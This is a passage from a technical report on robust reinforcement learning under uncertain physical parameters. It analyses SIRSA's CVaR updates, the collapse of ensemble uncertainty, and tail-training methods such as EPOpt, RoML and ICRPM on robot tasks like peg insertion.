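$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_a Q\left(s, a, \tilde{c}_{[i]}\right)\, \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s, \Xi)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\phi(s, \Xi)$ is the action the policy produces. The first factor in the sum is how much a small change in the action changes the predicted return, and the second is how much a change in the policy's parameters changes the action.

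Suppose 10 of the 50 sampled contexts have large pegs and 40 have small ones. Moving the action slightly towards the far box raises the predicted return by 2 per unit for a large peg and lowers it by 1 per unit for a small peg. At $\alpha = 0.5$, SIRSA averages the 25 lowest contexts, which are the 10 large pegs and 15 of the small ones. The average slope is

$$\frac{10 \times 2 - 15 \times 1}{25} = 0.2,$$

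so the update moves the action towards the far box. At $\alpha = 1$, all 50 contexts count, the slope is $(20 - 40)/50 = -0.4$, and the update moves the action towards the near box. At $\alpha = 0.25$, only 12 contexts remain and the slope rises to 1.5.

A single update is noisy. If each sampled peg has a 20% chance of being large, about 31% of 50-peg draws contain eight or fewer large pegs, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ these draws push the action towards the near box. Averaging over many states and updates removes most of this noise. On the peg task, Xie and colleagues tried between 25 and 200 samples and found no significant benefit above 50. More samples require more computation, because each update needs $\lfloor \alpha N \rfloor$ gradients.

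The critic's target contains no worst case, so each $Q$ value is an ordinary expected return in one context. Only the policy update is pessimistic, because it selects the lowest values. This keeps pessimism from building up as it does when an algorithm applies CVaR at every step. However, the critic as written receives the context but not the uncertainty set, although the policy's later actions depend on the set. Early in an episode, its prediction for a small peg therefore averages over runs in which the policy later went to the near box and runs in which it went to the far one. Giving the critic the set would remove this ambiguity.

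### The training loop and its two phases

Each iteration of the training loop has four stages:

1. The simulator picks a training context and supplies an initial uncertainty set.
2. At each time step, the policy acts on the current state and set, and the predictors update the set.
3. The algorithm stores the episode in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience, with a separate buffer for each training context.
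4. It draws batches from all the buffers and updates the critic, the policy and the predictors.

The predictors thus learn from motion that the policy produces while acting on their estimates. Yu and colleagues had to add this kind of data in separate rounds. A mismatch between training and use may remain, because the squared-error loss uses the initial set from the simulator, but after the first step of an episode the predictors receive a set they have already updated. Unless the training data also include updated sets, the predictors will receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, so a designer should store the updated sets with each transition.

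The policy first trains on the ordinary SAC objective for a fixed number of iterations, then switches to the CVaR objective. An untrained critic would rank the contexts almost at random, so selecting the worst of them at the start would achieve little.

| Task | SAC iterations | CVaR iterations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Minitaur | 150,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
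| Peg insertion | 150,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 2.5 million | 0.5 million | 3 million |

The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 256 units each, or 64 for the point mass. In peg insertion, the arm earns no reward until the peg is in a hole, so Xie and colleagues first trained an agent for 300,000 steps on a reward that gives more frequent feedback. They then started every method with that agent's stored experience. Critic training was unstable on the Minitaur, so they used eight critics and took the lower prediction of two chosen at random.

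### Why the spread can vanish without any learning

The width of the new set depends entirely on disagreement between the predictors, but squared error gives them no reason to disagree about something the history does not reveal. Suppose the context is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both values produce identical histories. A predictor that outputs $p$ has an expected squared error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2,$$

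which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. All four well-trained predictors therefore output 0.5, and their standard deviation is zero. The new set contains only the value 0.5, which is never the true context, although the history has revealed nothing.

Two predictors that output 0 and two that output 1 would give the right set, 0.5 ± 0.5. But each would have an expected error of 0.5, twice the 0.25 of a predictor that outputs the average, so training removes the disagreement that the method depends on.

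In their conference slides, Xie and colleagues present the ensemble as an estimate of the posterior distribution, which is the belief about the context after seeing the data. Under squared error, however, a well-trained ensemble estimates the mean of that distribution, and the spread of the ensemble's predictions shows how much the training runs differ. This argument follows from the loss function and is not a finding of Xie and colleagues.

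In the peg task, suppose the initial range for size is 0.0155 ± 0.002, so one peg in eight is too large for the near box's hole, which takes pegs up to 0.017. With the earlier payoffs of 40 for a peg that fits the near box and 25 for the far box, a policy with $\alpha = 0.25$ should go to the far box. A single movement reveals nothing about size, but after it well-trained predictors all output about 0.0155, so the range shrinks almost to a point. Every peg size in the new range fits the near hole, so the policy goes there and jams one peg in eight.

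Training would not necessarily correct this. When a large peg jams, the critic learns that large pegs earn no reward in the near box. But the policy update uses the critic only for contexts drawn from the current set, which no longer contains large pegs, so the update does not take the failure into account.

The collapse was probably not complete in the 2022 experiments. SIRSA's results on the peg task changed with $\alpha$. That would be hard to explain if every set had shrunk to a point, because 50 copies of one context have the same average at any $\alpha$. Networks trained on 800 contexts do not reach the exact conditional mean, and they generalise to new sets in slightly different ways, so some spread remains. But nothing makes the size of this spread match the real uncertainty. Larger ensembles would not fix the problem, since the extra predictors learn the same mean. Xie and colleagues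 found that using 8 or 16 predictors instead of 4 made no clear difference to returns on the peg task. This is consistent with the extra predictors learning the same mean, but also with four predictors being enough.

### Evidence from other ensembles

The same collapse has since appeared in a controlled experiment. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, studies a problem with a hidden bit that does not affect the available data but determines the answer to a later question, apart from 10% noise. More of the same data leaves the uncertainty due to the hidden bit at 0.368 nats. Young trained an ensemble of eight small networks on many such problems with the answers supplied, as in SIRSA. The ensemble's disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, about a thousandth of the correct 0.368.

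Young also proves more generally that if one prediction is best for the training objective and each network converges to it, disagreement between the networks goes to zero regardless of the real uncertainty. The proof and the experiment use log loss, which scores a predicted probability distribution, so the collapse is not specific to squared error. But under log loss, each network's own output still shows the uncertainty, because it assigns a probability of about one half to each answer. A network that outputs a single number under squared error cannot express this uncertainty.

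Spread can also be too large. Young analyses linear models with more coefficients than data points, where many different solutions fit the data perfectly. The spread then depends on the size of the random starting weights, which the designer sets for unrelated reasons. Something similar may happen to SIRSA's predictors for kinds of uncertainty sets that are rare in training.

Earlier, in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained five networks on squared error to predict a year from a large public dataset. They built intervals from the spread of the networks' predictions. Intervals that should have contained 80% of the test values contained only 20%.

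Other kinds of networks have the same problem. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that, in networks for data organised as linked points, separately trained members learn such similar functions that their disagreement is close to zero. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that members with highly correlated predictions produce narrow uncertainty estimates even when the shared prediction is wrong. None of these experiments tested SIRSA, but together with the calculation above they make it unsafe to treat its raw ensemble spread as a range of plausible contexts.

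### Predicting the variance

The smallest repair is to have each predictor output a variance $v_j$ as well as a mean $m_j$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train such networks by minimising

$$\frac{\log v_j}{2} + \frac{(c - m_j)^2}{2 v_j}.$$

The second term penalises a variance that is too small for the errors the network makes, and the first penalises one that is unnecessarily large. The variance of the whole ensemble is then

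$$\sigma'^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} v_j + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\left(m_j - \mu'\right)^2.$$

SIRSA uses only the second sum. In the example with contexts 0 and 1, every predictor would learn a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The second sum is still zero, but the first gives a width of 0.5, so the set again includes both possible values.

On the year-prediction data, this change brought the intervals close to their intended coverage. On a standard house-price dataset, one network that predicted a variance scored 2.55 on a measure that penalises misplaced confidence (lower is better). Ten networks trained on squared error scored 10.61, though their point predictions were about equally accurate. The practice is now common; for example, each model in Lin and colleagues' 2026 ensemble predicts a Gaussian distribution over next states and rewards.

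The model can inflate its predicted variance during training, which weakens the penalty for errors and leaves a poor estimate of the mean. *DeepUQ* (2024) addresses this with a modified loss that weights each data point by its predicted variance raised to the power $\beta$. This is the loss above when $\beta = 0$ and reduces to squared error when $\beta = 1$, so a designer would choose a value in between.

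Even a perfectly estimated standard deviation would make SIRSA's sets too narrow. If all sizes in a range are equally likely, their standard deviation is half the range's width divided by $\sqrt{3}$. For the range 0.0155 ± 0.002, it is about 0.00115. If the new set extends only this far from the centre, its largest peg is 0.01665, which fits the near hole, so the policy would again go to the wrong box.

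The recursion makes this worse. If each update treats the belief as uniform over the previous range and divides the range's width by $\sqrt{3}$, ten uninformative steps shrink the range by a factor of 243. Multiplying the standard deviation by $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73) before using it as a width prevents this. The range then contains about 92% of a normally distributed belief, and a designer who wants more can use a larger multiplier.

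Overlapping histories cause a related error. If the predictors receive the last $H$ transitions at every step, each transition enters up to $H$ consecutive updates, even though the input set already reflects it after the first. The method then counts one observation as several. A designer can avoid both problems by dropping the recursion and giving the predictors the initial set and the full history at each step. This requires a network that can process histories of varying length.

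### Keeping several explanations

A mean and a variance describe a single cluster of plausible values, but the data may support several. The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that many parameter settings can produce the same motion, so probability distributions over simulator parameters often have many separate peaks.

*BayesSim* (2019) handles this with a network that outputs a mixture, a weighted sum of several simple distributions. It draws parameters $\theta_n$, simulates data $x_n$ from each, and trains the network $q$ to maximise

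$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log q(\theta_n \mid x_n),$$

which rewards the network for assigning high probability to the parameters that produced the data. In the earlier example, such a network can place half the probability near 0 and half near 1. According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), experiments in simulation showed that mixture outputs can recover several parameter settings that explain the same motion. Later methods replaced mixtures with normalizing flows, networks that can represent more complicated distributions.

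SIRSA's policy accepts only a centre and a width, so a designer would have to summarise the mixture as a box. A box from 0 to 1 contains both explanations but also everything between them, including contexts the data have ruled out. The policy update can avoid those contexts by drawing its 50 contexts directly from the mixture and using the box only as the policy's input. However, the policy would then have to take the same action for two different mixtures with the same box. Giving it the mixture's weights and peaks would let it distinguish them, but would make its input larger.

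A wide belief can also make policy training harder, even when it is accurate. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) gives the example of a robot that slides uncontrollably at very low friction and gets stuck at high friction, so it earns little reward to learn from in either case. The paper uses a second policy to limit how far each training context may lie from the centre of the belief. In SIRSA, such a limit would have to allow the bad contexts that the policy is supposed to guard against.

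Particle filters keep a set of candidate parameter values and update it as data arrive, without needing a trained predictor. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) combines such a filter with a planner that optimises an ordinary path and a robust one together, while limiting the probability of breaking a safety constraint.

### Removing only what the data rule out

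Set-membership estimation starts from the full set and removes only the values that contradict an observation. Xu and Li (2026), in *Set Membership Estimation for Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits*, apply it to repeated choices between options with unknown rewards. The same rule works for the arm's movement strength $\theta$ if the measured movement $y_t$ equals $\theta u_t$ plus noise, where $u_t$ is the command and the noise never exceeds a known bound $e$:

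$$\Theta_t = \Theta_{t-1} \cap \left\{\theta : |y_t - \theta u_t| \le e\right\}.$$

With $e = 0.05$ and a command of 1, a measured movement of 1.23 allows values from 1.18 to 1.28. A second measurement of 1.16 allows values from 1.11 to 1.21, so only values from 1.18 to 1.21 fit both measurements. The peg's size does not appear in the equation, so its range does not narrow until contact.

If the noise bound is valid, the set always contains the true value. Xu and Li also give an example in which the set never shrinks in a direction that the data do not test. This is harmless there because that direction does not affect the rewards. The peg's size does affect the reward, so the policy needs to receive the full remaining range of sizes.

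The guarantee fails if the bound is too small, because an unusual measurement can then remove the true value, and later updates can never restore it. The list of constraints also grows with every observation, although faster approximations exist. The method needs an equation that links the parameters to the data, which is much harder to write for a peg scraping against the edge of a hole than for free movement. A designer with only a simulator could approximate the rule by simulating the recorded actions in many sampled contexts and discarding the contexts whose simulated motion differs too much from the real motion, but this may be too slow to repeat at every time step.

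Statistical confidence sets are an alternative when noise has no firm bound. *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (2026) fits the parameters by recursive least squares, which updates the estimate with each new batch of data, and surrounds the estimate with an ellipsoid. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the ellipsoid contains the true parameters at every iteration. The proof requires a model that is linear in its unknown parameters and data varied enough to identify all of them. The peg task does not supply such data before contact.

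For SIRSA, the most practical approach seems to be using set-membership or least-squares estimates for parameters that have simple equations and predictors with learned variances for the rest. If simulation tests show that a parameter cannot be identified before the decision, the designer can switch off its update until then and pass the initial range to the policy unchanged. This is simple and removes the most dangerous form of the collapse.

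### What the method needs

Training requires a simulator that can produce many contexts and provide the true value of each. Xie and colleagues leave training with unobserved contexts to future work, and suggest learning a representation of the context from the data. But an operator could then no longer state the initial set in physical terms, such as a range of peg sizes.

At deployment, the operator only has to give SIRSA an initial set. An operator who knows nothing about a particular machine can use the full training range, as long as the machine lies within it. The predictors must also run at every time step, which takes little compute because they are four small networks.

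### Checking the identification model

The most direct check is coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true context. A designer can measure it in simulation on contexts held out from training. With 1000 test episodes and a target of 95%, chance alone moves the measured coverage by about 0.7 percentage points, so 90% would be clear evidence that the sets are too narrow.

The target coverage has to match how the width is defined. If the width is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, the range for a single parameter should contain the true value only about 68% of the time. With eight independent parameters, all eight ranges would contain their true values only about 5% of the time, so a policy that plans for the worst context in such a set would usually be using a set that excludes the true context.

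Coverage should be measured at the moment of decision and separately for the cases that matter. Suppose 80% of pegs are small, and the set always contains their true size but contains the true size of large pegs only half the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but all the failures occur with the large pegs, which are the ones that jam. Coverage must also be considered together with the set's width, because a model that never narrows the initial set has perfect coverage but is useless for parameters it could have identified.

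Good calibration doesn't show whether better evidence could be obtained. As Young points out, a predictor that correctly gives even odds passes every calibration test, even though one observation of a different kind, such as measuring the peg before the episode, might settle the question.

Several other checks take little extra work:

- Compare the reported width with the predictors' actual error. For an evenly filled range of 0.0155 ± 0.002, always guessing the centre gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.00115. If the predictors do no better but report a width of 0.0001, the width is false precision.
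- Run the update repeatedly on histories that end before contact. The range for peg size should not shrink.
- Plot the estimates against the true values, as Yu and colleagues did. Estimates that stay near the average for every true value show that the network has not identified the parameter.
- Test on histories from the final policy, since a predictor may be accurate only on the kind of motion that an earlier policy produced.

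The last comparison uses returns. *BAPR* separates the controller's limits from losses due to wrong inference by including a reference controller that receives the true conditions. For SIRSA, a designer can run the same policy with three inputs: a very narrow set around the true context, the set from the predictors, and the initial set without any updates. If returns are poor with the narrow set, the policy itself needs more training. If the worst-case return is lower with the predictors' set than with the initial set, the updates are removing contexts that the policy still needs to guard against.

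## Training on the hardest environments without spoiling the policy

A policy trained only on its worst cases can do worse in those cases than a policy trained on the average. The best-known method of this kind comes from Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*. EPOpt repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of contexts and run one episode in each.
2. Find the return that a fraction $\alpha$ of the episodes do not exceed.
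3. Keep the episodes at or below that return and discard the rest.
4. Update the policy on the episodes that remain.

Xie and colleagues ran EPOpt and Multi-Set EPOpt, their version that receives the uncertainty set, on the peg task. The table gives worst-case and average returns over ten training runs.

| $\alpha$ | EPOpt, worst | EPOpt, average | Multi-Set EPOpt, worst | Multi-Set EPOpt, average |
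|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 11.4 | 17.7 | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| 0.75 | 43.2 | 75.1 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| 1 | 41.3 | 93.7 | 67.4 | 77.8 |

(Many of these scores exceed 50, the most that a 50-step episode with a reward of 0 or 1 per step can earn. The published description of the reward must be incomplete, so the scores are useful only for comparison.)

At $\alpha = 0.25$, EPOpt's worst-case and average scores were both zero, so its policies inserted essentially no pegs of any size. Excessive caution cannot explain this, because the far box takes every peg and a perfectly cautious policy would earn something in every context. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the worst-case score was 11.4 with a standard error of 7.6. Since returns cannot be negative, this spread suggests that a few of the ten runs learned the task and most scored close to zero.

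The other tasks show the same pattern. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.25 cut Multi-Set EPOpt's worst-case return from 183 to 99 on the Minitaur and from 3811 to 2148 on the half-cheetah.

The original EPOpt experiments had the opposite result. On a simulated one-legged hopper with uncertain mass, friction, damping and inertia, training on the worst tenth of episodes raised the 10th-percentile return from 1354 to 2848, while the average return fell only from 3224 to 3063. But the conditions were much more favourable, because the hopper earned reward at every step for moving forward and staying upright, and each update started from 240 episodes, so 24 remained after filtering. Rajeswaran and colleagues also found that filtering from the start made learning unstable when $\alpha$ was small, so they used all episodes for the first 100 of 200 iterations.

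### Fewer episodes and noisier updates

The usual estimate of the CVaR gradient, which *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) introduced, uses only the episodes in the tail:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i:\, R_i \le \hat{q}} (R_i - \hat{q}) \, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau_i).$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of episode $\tau_i$, $N$ is the number of episodes in the batch, and $\hat{q}$ is the estimated $\alpha$-quantile of the returns. The last factor is the change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ that makes the actions of episode $i$ more likely.

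Only about $\alpha N$ of the $N$ episodes in a batch contribute to the gradient estimate, so its variance is roughly $1/\alpha$ times that of a gradient that uses the whole batch. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the same precision requires about 20 times as many episodes.

The factor $R_i - \hat{q}$ is never positive, so the update makes bad episodes less likely but never directly reinforces a good one. If all tail episodes have the same return, the factor is zero for each and the update vanishes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this "blindness to success". In the paper's test maze, up to 90% of a standard method's episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard who charges a toll on the shortest route, so they all ended with the same low return. The best strategy was a longer route around the guard, but the episodes from which the policy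 might have learned it were not in the tail.

They also prove that waiting for a lucky batch is hopeless. Suppose a fraction $\beta > \alpha$ of episodes share the lowest return. The probability that the method escapes within $n$ updates is then at most

$$n\, e^{-2N(\beta - \alpha)^2}.$$

If $\alpha = 0.25$, each batch has 100 episodes and half of all peg insertions fail, the chance of escape per update is below four in a million.

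Xie and colleagues built the EPOpt they tested on SAC with a replay buffer, so it works somewhat differently. To fill a batch of size $D$, it draws $D/\alpha$ stored transitions, sorts them by the return of the episode they came from, and keeps the $D$ with the lowest returns. The batch therefore stays the same size, so the factor of $1/\alpha$ cannot fully explain the scores.

The selection itself is probably the larger problem. At $\alpha = 0.25$, if at least a quarter of the drawn transitions come from episodes that earned nothing, the batch contains no reward, and both the policy and the critic learn only from failures. Xie and colleagues gave every method the stored experience of an agent that had already practised the task, but this filter would remove that agent's successes. It would also keep selecting old failures, which are weak evidence of which contexts are hard for the current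 policy. This explanation fits the zero score, but Xie and colleagues did not test it.

### How a critic biases the gradient

A second problem arises when the method uses a learned critic. Ordinary policy gradient methods reduce noise by subtracting a *baseline*, often the critic's prediction of the expected return, from each return. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves their gradient estimates unbiased, because the probabilities of all possible episodes add up to 1. An update that makes some episodes more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount, so the baseline's effects cancel on average.

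This cancellation fails in the tail. An update can move probability from good episodes to bad ones, which pushes other episodes out of the worst fraction $\alpha$. The correct gradient accounts for these displaced episodes, whose return is exactly the quantile $q_\alpha$. Up to a constant factor, it is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{q_\alpha} (x - q_\alpha)\, \nabla_\theta P_\theta(x)\, dx,$$

where $P_\theta(x)$ is the probability density of return $x$. Replacing $q_\alpha$ with any other baseline generally adds an error.

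The error can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose the tail contains returns of 0, 8 and 10, and the quantile is 10. A proposed update makes a return of 0 more likely by one percentage point and a return of 8 more likely by two, at the expense of returns above 10. The three added points push out three points' worth of episodes with a return of 10, so the change is

$$0.01 \times (0 - 10) + 0.02 \times (8 - 10) = -0.14.$$

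The update is harmful. With a baseline of 0, the same calculation gives $+0.16$, and the method would adopt it.

Using the quantile as the baseline instead of a critic avoids this bias, but it makes the gradient noisier, and discarding episodes already adds noise. Rajeswaran and colleagues compromised by fitting a simple linear baseline only to the episodes in the tail, which worked well in their tests.

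### Taking the tail over contexts

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) showed that the bias disappears if the tail consists of contexts instead of episodes. The paper studies meta-reinforcement learning, where a policy adapts to an unknown task from its history. Its tasks correspond to contexts in this report.

Let $V_c$ be the policy's expected return in context $c$, and let $D(c)$ be the probability density of the contexts. The tail $\Omega_\alpha$ contains the contexts whose values are at or below the $\alpha$-quantile of $V_c$. Up to the same constant factor, the gradient of CVaR is then

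$$\int_{\Omega_\alpha} D(c) \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} (x - b)\, \nabla_\theta P_{\theta,c}(x)\, dx\, dc$$

for any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the policy's parameters.

The first of two effects the proof has to deal with is that contexts enter and leave the tail as the policy changes. The policy cannot change how likely a large peg is, and the tail's total probability stays at $\alpha$, so equal amounts of probability enter and leave. The contexts at the boundary all have the same value, so exchanging them has no first-order effect on the average.

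The second is the effect of the baseline. Within each context in the tail, the inner integral covers every return, including the good ones. Their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the policy does, so the baseline cancels as it does in ordinary training. The policy also learns directly from successes in hard contexts. If one attempt with a large peg reaches the far box and another jams, both contribute to the update, and the successful one becomes more likely.

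The theorem assumes that returns within a context vary continuously and that $V_c$ is a continuous function of $c$. The peg task satisfies neither assumption, because its returns count whole steps and the value of a policy that favours the near box jumps at the largest peg size that fits. The theorem also needs the true values $V_c$ to decide which contexts belong in the tail. In practice, a method has to estimate each value by averaging several runs. With only one run, a lucky or unlucky result decides whether the context counts as hard, which brings back part of the original problem.

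SIRSA's update follows much of the same logic. It ranks contexts by predicted expected return, so one unlucky episode does not put an easy context in the tail. Its gradient follows the slope of the critic's prediction and needs no baseline. Because the critic trains on all stored episodes, filtering discards predictions but no simulated experience.

The theorem does not fully cover SIRSA, though. SIRSA ranks contexts separately in each state, and the set it draws from depends on the history and therefore on the policy's earlier actions. Errors in the critic also matter more than in ordinary training. If several contexts have equal true values but noisy predictions, the lowest predictions tend to be underestimates, so the update concentrates on the critic's errors. SIRSA's first phase of ordinary training should reduce these errors.

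### Oversampling hard contexts with RoML

Even without the bias, filtering wastes data. Greenberg and colleagues prove that drawing contexts directly from the tail would reduce gradient variance by a factor of at least $1/\alpha$, which would make up for the data lost to filtering. Their algorithm, Robust Meta RL (RoML), approximates this sampling by learning which contexts are hard.

RoML uses the *cross-entropy method*, a standard technique for sampling rare events. It draws from an adjustable distribution, finds the samples that meet some criterion, and shifts the distribution towards them. The designer first writes the original distribution of contexts as one member $D_{\phi_0}$ of a family $D_\phi$. For example, a parameter spread evenly over a range fits into the Beta family, which can also favour one end of the range. Each iteration then has five steps:

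1. Draw most of the batch from the current distribution $D_\phi$. Draw a fixed share from the original distribution, so that easy contexts do not disappear.
2. Run the policy in every context, and train it on all of the results with the existing learning algorithm.
3. Give each context drawn from $D_\phi$ the weight $w_i = D_{\phi_0}(c_i)/D_\phi(c_i)$, and each context from the original distribution a weight of 1. Use the weights to estimate the $\alpha$-quantile of returns under the original distribution.
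4. Select the contexts with returns at or below that quantile. If these make up less than a fraction $\beta$ of the batch, select the lowest fraction $\beta$ instead, so that the next step has enough data.
5. Choose the $\phi$ that makes the selected contexts most likely, again using the weights.

The weights in step 3 keep the target fixed. Suppose 20% of pegs are large, but the sampler draws them 60% of the time. Each large peg gets a weight of $0.2/0.6 = 1/3$ and each small one a weight of $0.8/0.4 = 2$. In a batch of ten, the six large pegs have a total weight of 2 and the four small ones a total weight of 8, which restores the true shares of 20% and 80%. Without the correction, the method would select the worst quarter of an already difficult batch, and the contexts it treats as hard would become more extreme with each iteration.

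Greenberg and colleagues tested RoML on simulated half-cheetahs, humanoids and four-legged "ants" with varying goals, masses and other physical properties. They added it to two existing algorithms, VariBAD in 12 environments and PEARL in six of those 12, which gave 18 comparisons. Each comparison used 30 training runs, 1000 test contexts and $\alpha = 0.05$, and RoML kept the settings of the algorithm it modified.

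RoML improved CVaR in all 18 comparisons, but the gains varied widely. With VariBAD on half-cheetahs of varying mass, CVaR rose from 1072 to 1259, while in one of the PEARL comparisons it rose only from 1140 to 1141. In three comparisons, the gain was smaller than the reported variation between runs. The average return improved in five comparisons and fell in the other 13. With PEARL on half-cheetahs of varying mass, head size and damping, it fell from 1655 to 1437, while CVaR rose only from 800 to 808.

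Greenberg and colleagues also tested simple tail filtering, which trains only on the worst contexts in each batch. It worked on a small navigation task, where the agent learned to avoid a slippery bridge, but failed in all the half-cheetah environments. With varying mass, its CVaR was 38, compared with 1072 for ordinary VariBAD, and longer training did not help. They suggest that the cause may be the small number of contexts left in each batch. However, they ran each context only once per update (two consecutive episodes with the same policy memory), so noise in the ranking could also have contributed. The failure therefore isn't evidence against the theorem, which assumes a correct ranking.

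The choice of which environments to oversample needs to be updated as the policy changes. In another test, a simpler sampler identified the hardest five of its first 100 contexts and drew only from those for the rest of training. The resulting policies had a lower CVaR than ordinary VariBAD in three of four environments, and a lower CVaR than RoML in all four.

RoML has several limits:

- The designer must control which contexts appear in training and know their original distribution. A simulator normally meets both conditions.
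- The family $D_\phi$ restricts what the sampler can learn. The Beta distributions in these tests can favour only one end of a parameter's range. If a robot fails on both very slippery and very sticky floors, they cannot oversample both.
- Contexts without a natural order, such as a list of unrelated machines, give the sampler no basis for generalising from one to the next.
- RoML has a single tail, whereas multi-set robustness needs one for each uncertainty set. A single sampler would favour sets that are difficult throughout and neglect the worst contexts in easier sets. A designer could instead learn a sampler that takes the set as input, but this is untested.

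### Newer ways to find hard contexts

Methods from 2025 and 2026 train a small model to predict how difficult each context will be, then run only the contexts predicted to be hard. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) introduced this approach, known as MPTS. Predicting difficulty takes much less compute than simulating episodes, so the method can screen many more contexts than it runs.

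Picking the contexts with the worst predicted performance can make training too narrow. *Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang et al., 2025) reports that MPTS collapsed on a walking task when it chose from a pool eight times the size of its training batch, because the chosen contexts clustered in a small range. The paper proves that this clustering becomes almost certain as the pool grows if difficulty has a single peak. In the peg task, such a sampler would choose only the largest pegs, and the policy would get no practice near the size where the best box changes.

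The PDTS method rewards variety by choosing a batch that maximises the total predicted difficulty plus a multiple of the squared distances between the chosen contexts. With this change, it could use a pool 64 times the batch size. On two half-cheetah tasks, its average return over the worst 5% of contexts was 993 and 1296, compared with 855 and 1197 for RoML and 945 and 1209 for MPTS.

Difficulty predictions also go out of date. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao et al., 2026) points out that earlier predictors learn from the current policy's returns, but the contexts they select will train the next policy. An update may fix one weakness and create another, changing how contexts rank by difficulty. More data cannot remove this error, which can be proportional to the size of the policy update. The paper's predictor, ICRPM,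 instead learns from pairs of consecutive training rounds and uses the latest results to predict returns after the next update. If it captures the trend well, the remaining error from the delay scales with the square of the update size.

The table gives the average return over the worst 10% of contexts in their tests, with ten runs per method.

| Task | Plain average | Tail filtering | MPTS | ICRPM |
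|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, varying target speed | −209.9 | −195.5 | −184.0 | −180.2 |
| Walker, varying target speed | −34.2 | −26.0 | −27.9 | −1.5 |
| Reaching arm, varying target | −31.1 | −26.5 | −33.2 | −27.8 |
| Lunar lander, varying engine strength | 185.5 | 96.8 | 251.8 | 265.8 |
| Four-joint robot arm (ErgoReacher) | 70.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 78.3 |

Tail filtering beat plain averaging on four of the five tasks but did much worse on the lunar lander. ICRPM beat MPTS on all five and took only about 8% longer than plain averaging on the walker task.

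These methods probably improve on RoML, but the only direct evidence is Qu and colleagues' comparison on two tasks. Wen and colleagues' table has no separate entry for RoML, and neither group tested a policy that receives an uncertainty set.

Another approach keeps the ordinary sampling but changes how the policy learns from the samples. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) reviews a 2025 method called return capping, which lowers every return above a chosen quantile to that quantile. With a cap of 25, a failed insertion counts as 0 and a successful one as 25, even if it earned 40. The policy can then learn from successes but gains nothing extra from returns above the cap. The cap should be the quantile that the best policy would achieve, which the designer has to estimate.

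Luo and Delage's own method adds a second way to compute the same objective. CVaR is the average of the quantiles below $\alpha$, and quantiles have a step-by-step update rule that can use every episode. In their tests, combining the two gradients substantially improved on the standard method. Both approaches define the tail over episodes, so they also guard against bad luck within a context, which SIRSA averages out.

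### Recognising and repairing failed tail training

The most useful check is to train a second policy on the plain average and compare the two policies' CVaR on held-out contexts, at the $\alpha$ used for tail training. If the average-trained policy scores higher, tail training has failed, because the other policy does better on the objective that tail training was meant to optimize. A tail-trained policy that is merely cautious should have a lower average but a higher CVaR. EPOpt's peg policies at $\alpha = 0.25$ were worse on both the average and the worst case.

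The designer should also check the difficulty ranking during training by running several episodes in each of perhaps 50 contexts, ranking the contexts by average return, and comparing that ranking with the predicted one. Wen and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The same test works for SIRSA's critic if each episode starts from the state and action whose value the critic predicts.

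Other signs suggest more specific repairs:

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest returns in each batch are identical | The tail contains no successes to learn from | Start at $\alpha = 1$ and lower it gradually, or reward partial progress |
| A few runs succeed and most score near zero | Tail training began before the policy had learned the task | Train on the average for longer first |
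| Updates change direction from batch to batch | Too few episodes in the tail | Use larger batches or oversample hard contexts |
| A context moves in and out of the tail by chance | One episode decides its rank | Average several episodes, or rank with a critic trained on all the data |
| The chosen contexts cluster in a narrow range | The sampler has become too selective | Reward variety, or reserve part of each batch for ordinary contexts |

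Greenberg et al. (2022) gradually reduced $\alpha$ while oversampling hard conditions. The policy therefore saw difficult cases early in training, when $\alpha$ was still high enough for it to learn from the successes among them.

If these repairs don't work, the designer can raise the $\alpha$ used in training. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 more than tripled Multi-Set EPOpt's worst-case score on the peg task.

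## Handling changing conditions and environments outside the sets

A set-conditioned policy prepares only for the contexts in the set it receives. A real machine can fall outside that set in three ways:

- **The initial set is wrong.** The operator enters a range of 0.7 to 0.9 for the strength of the arm's movements, but the true value is 1.2.
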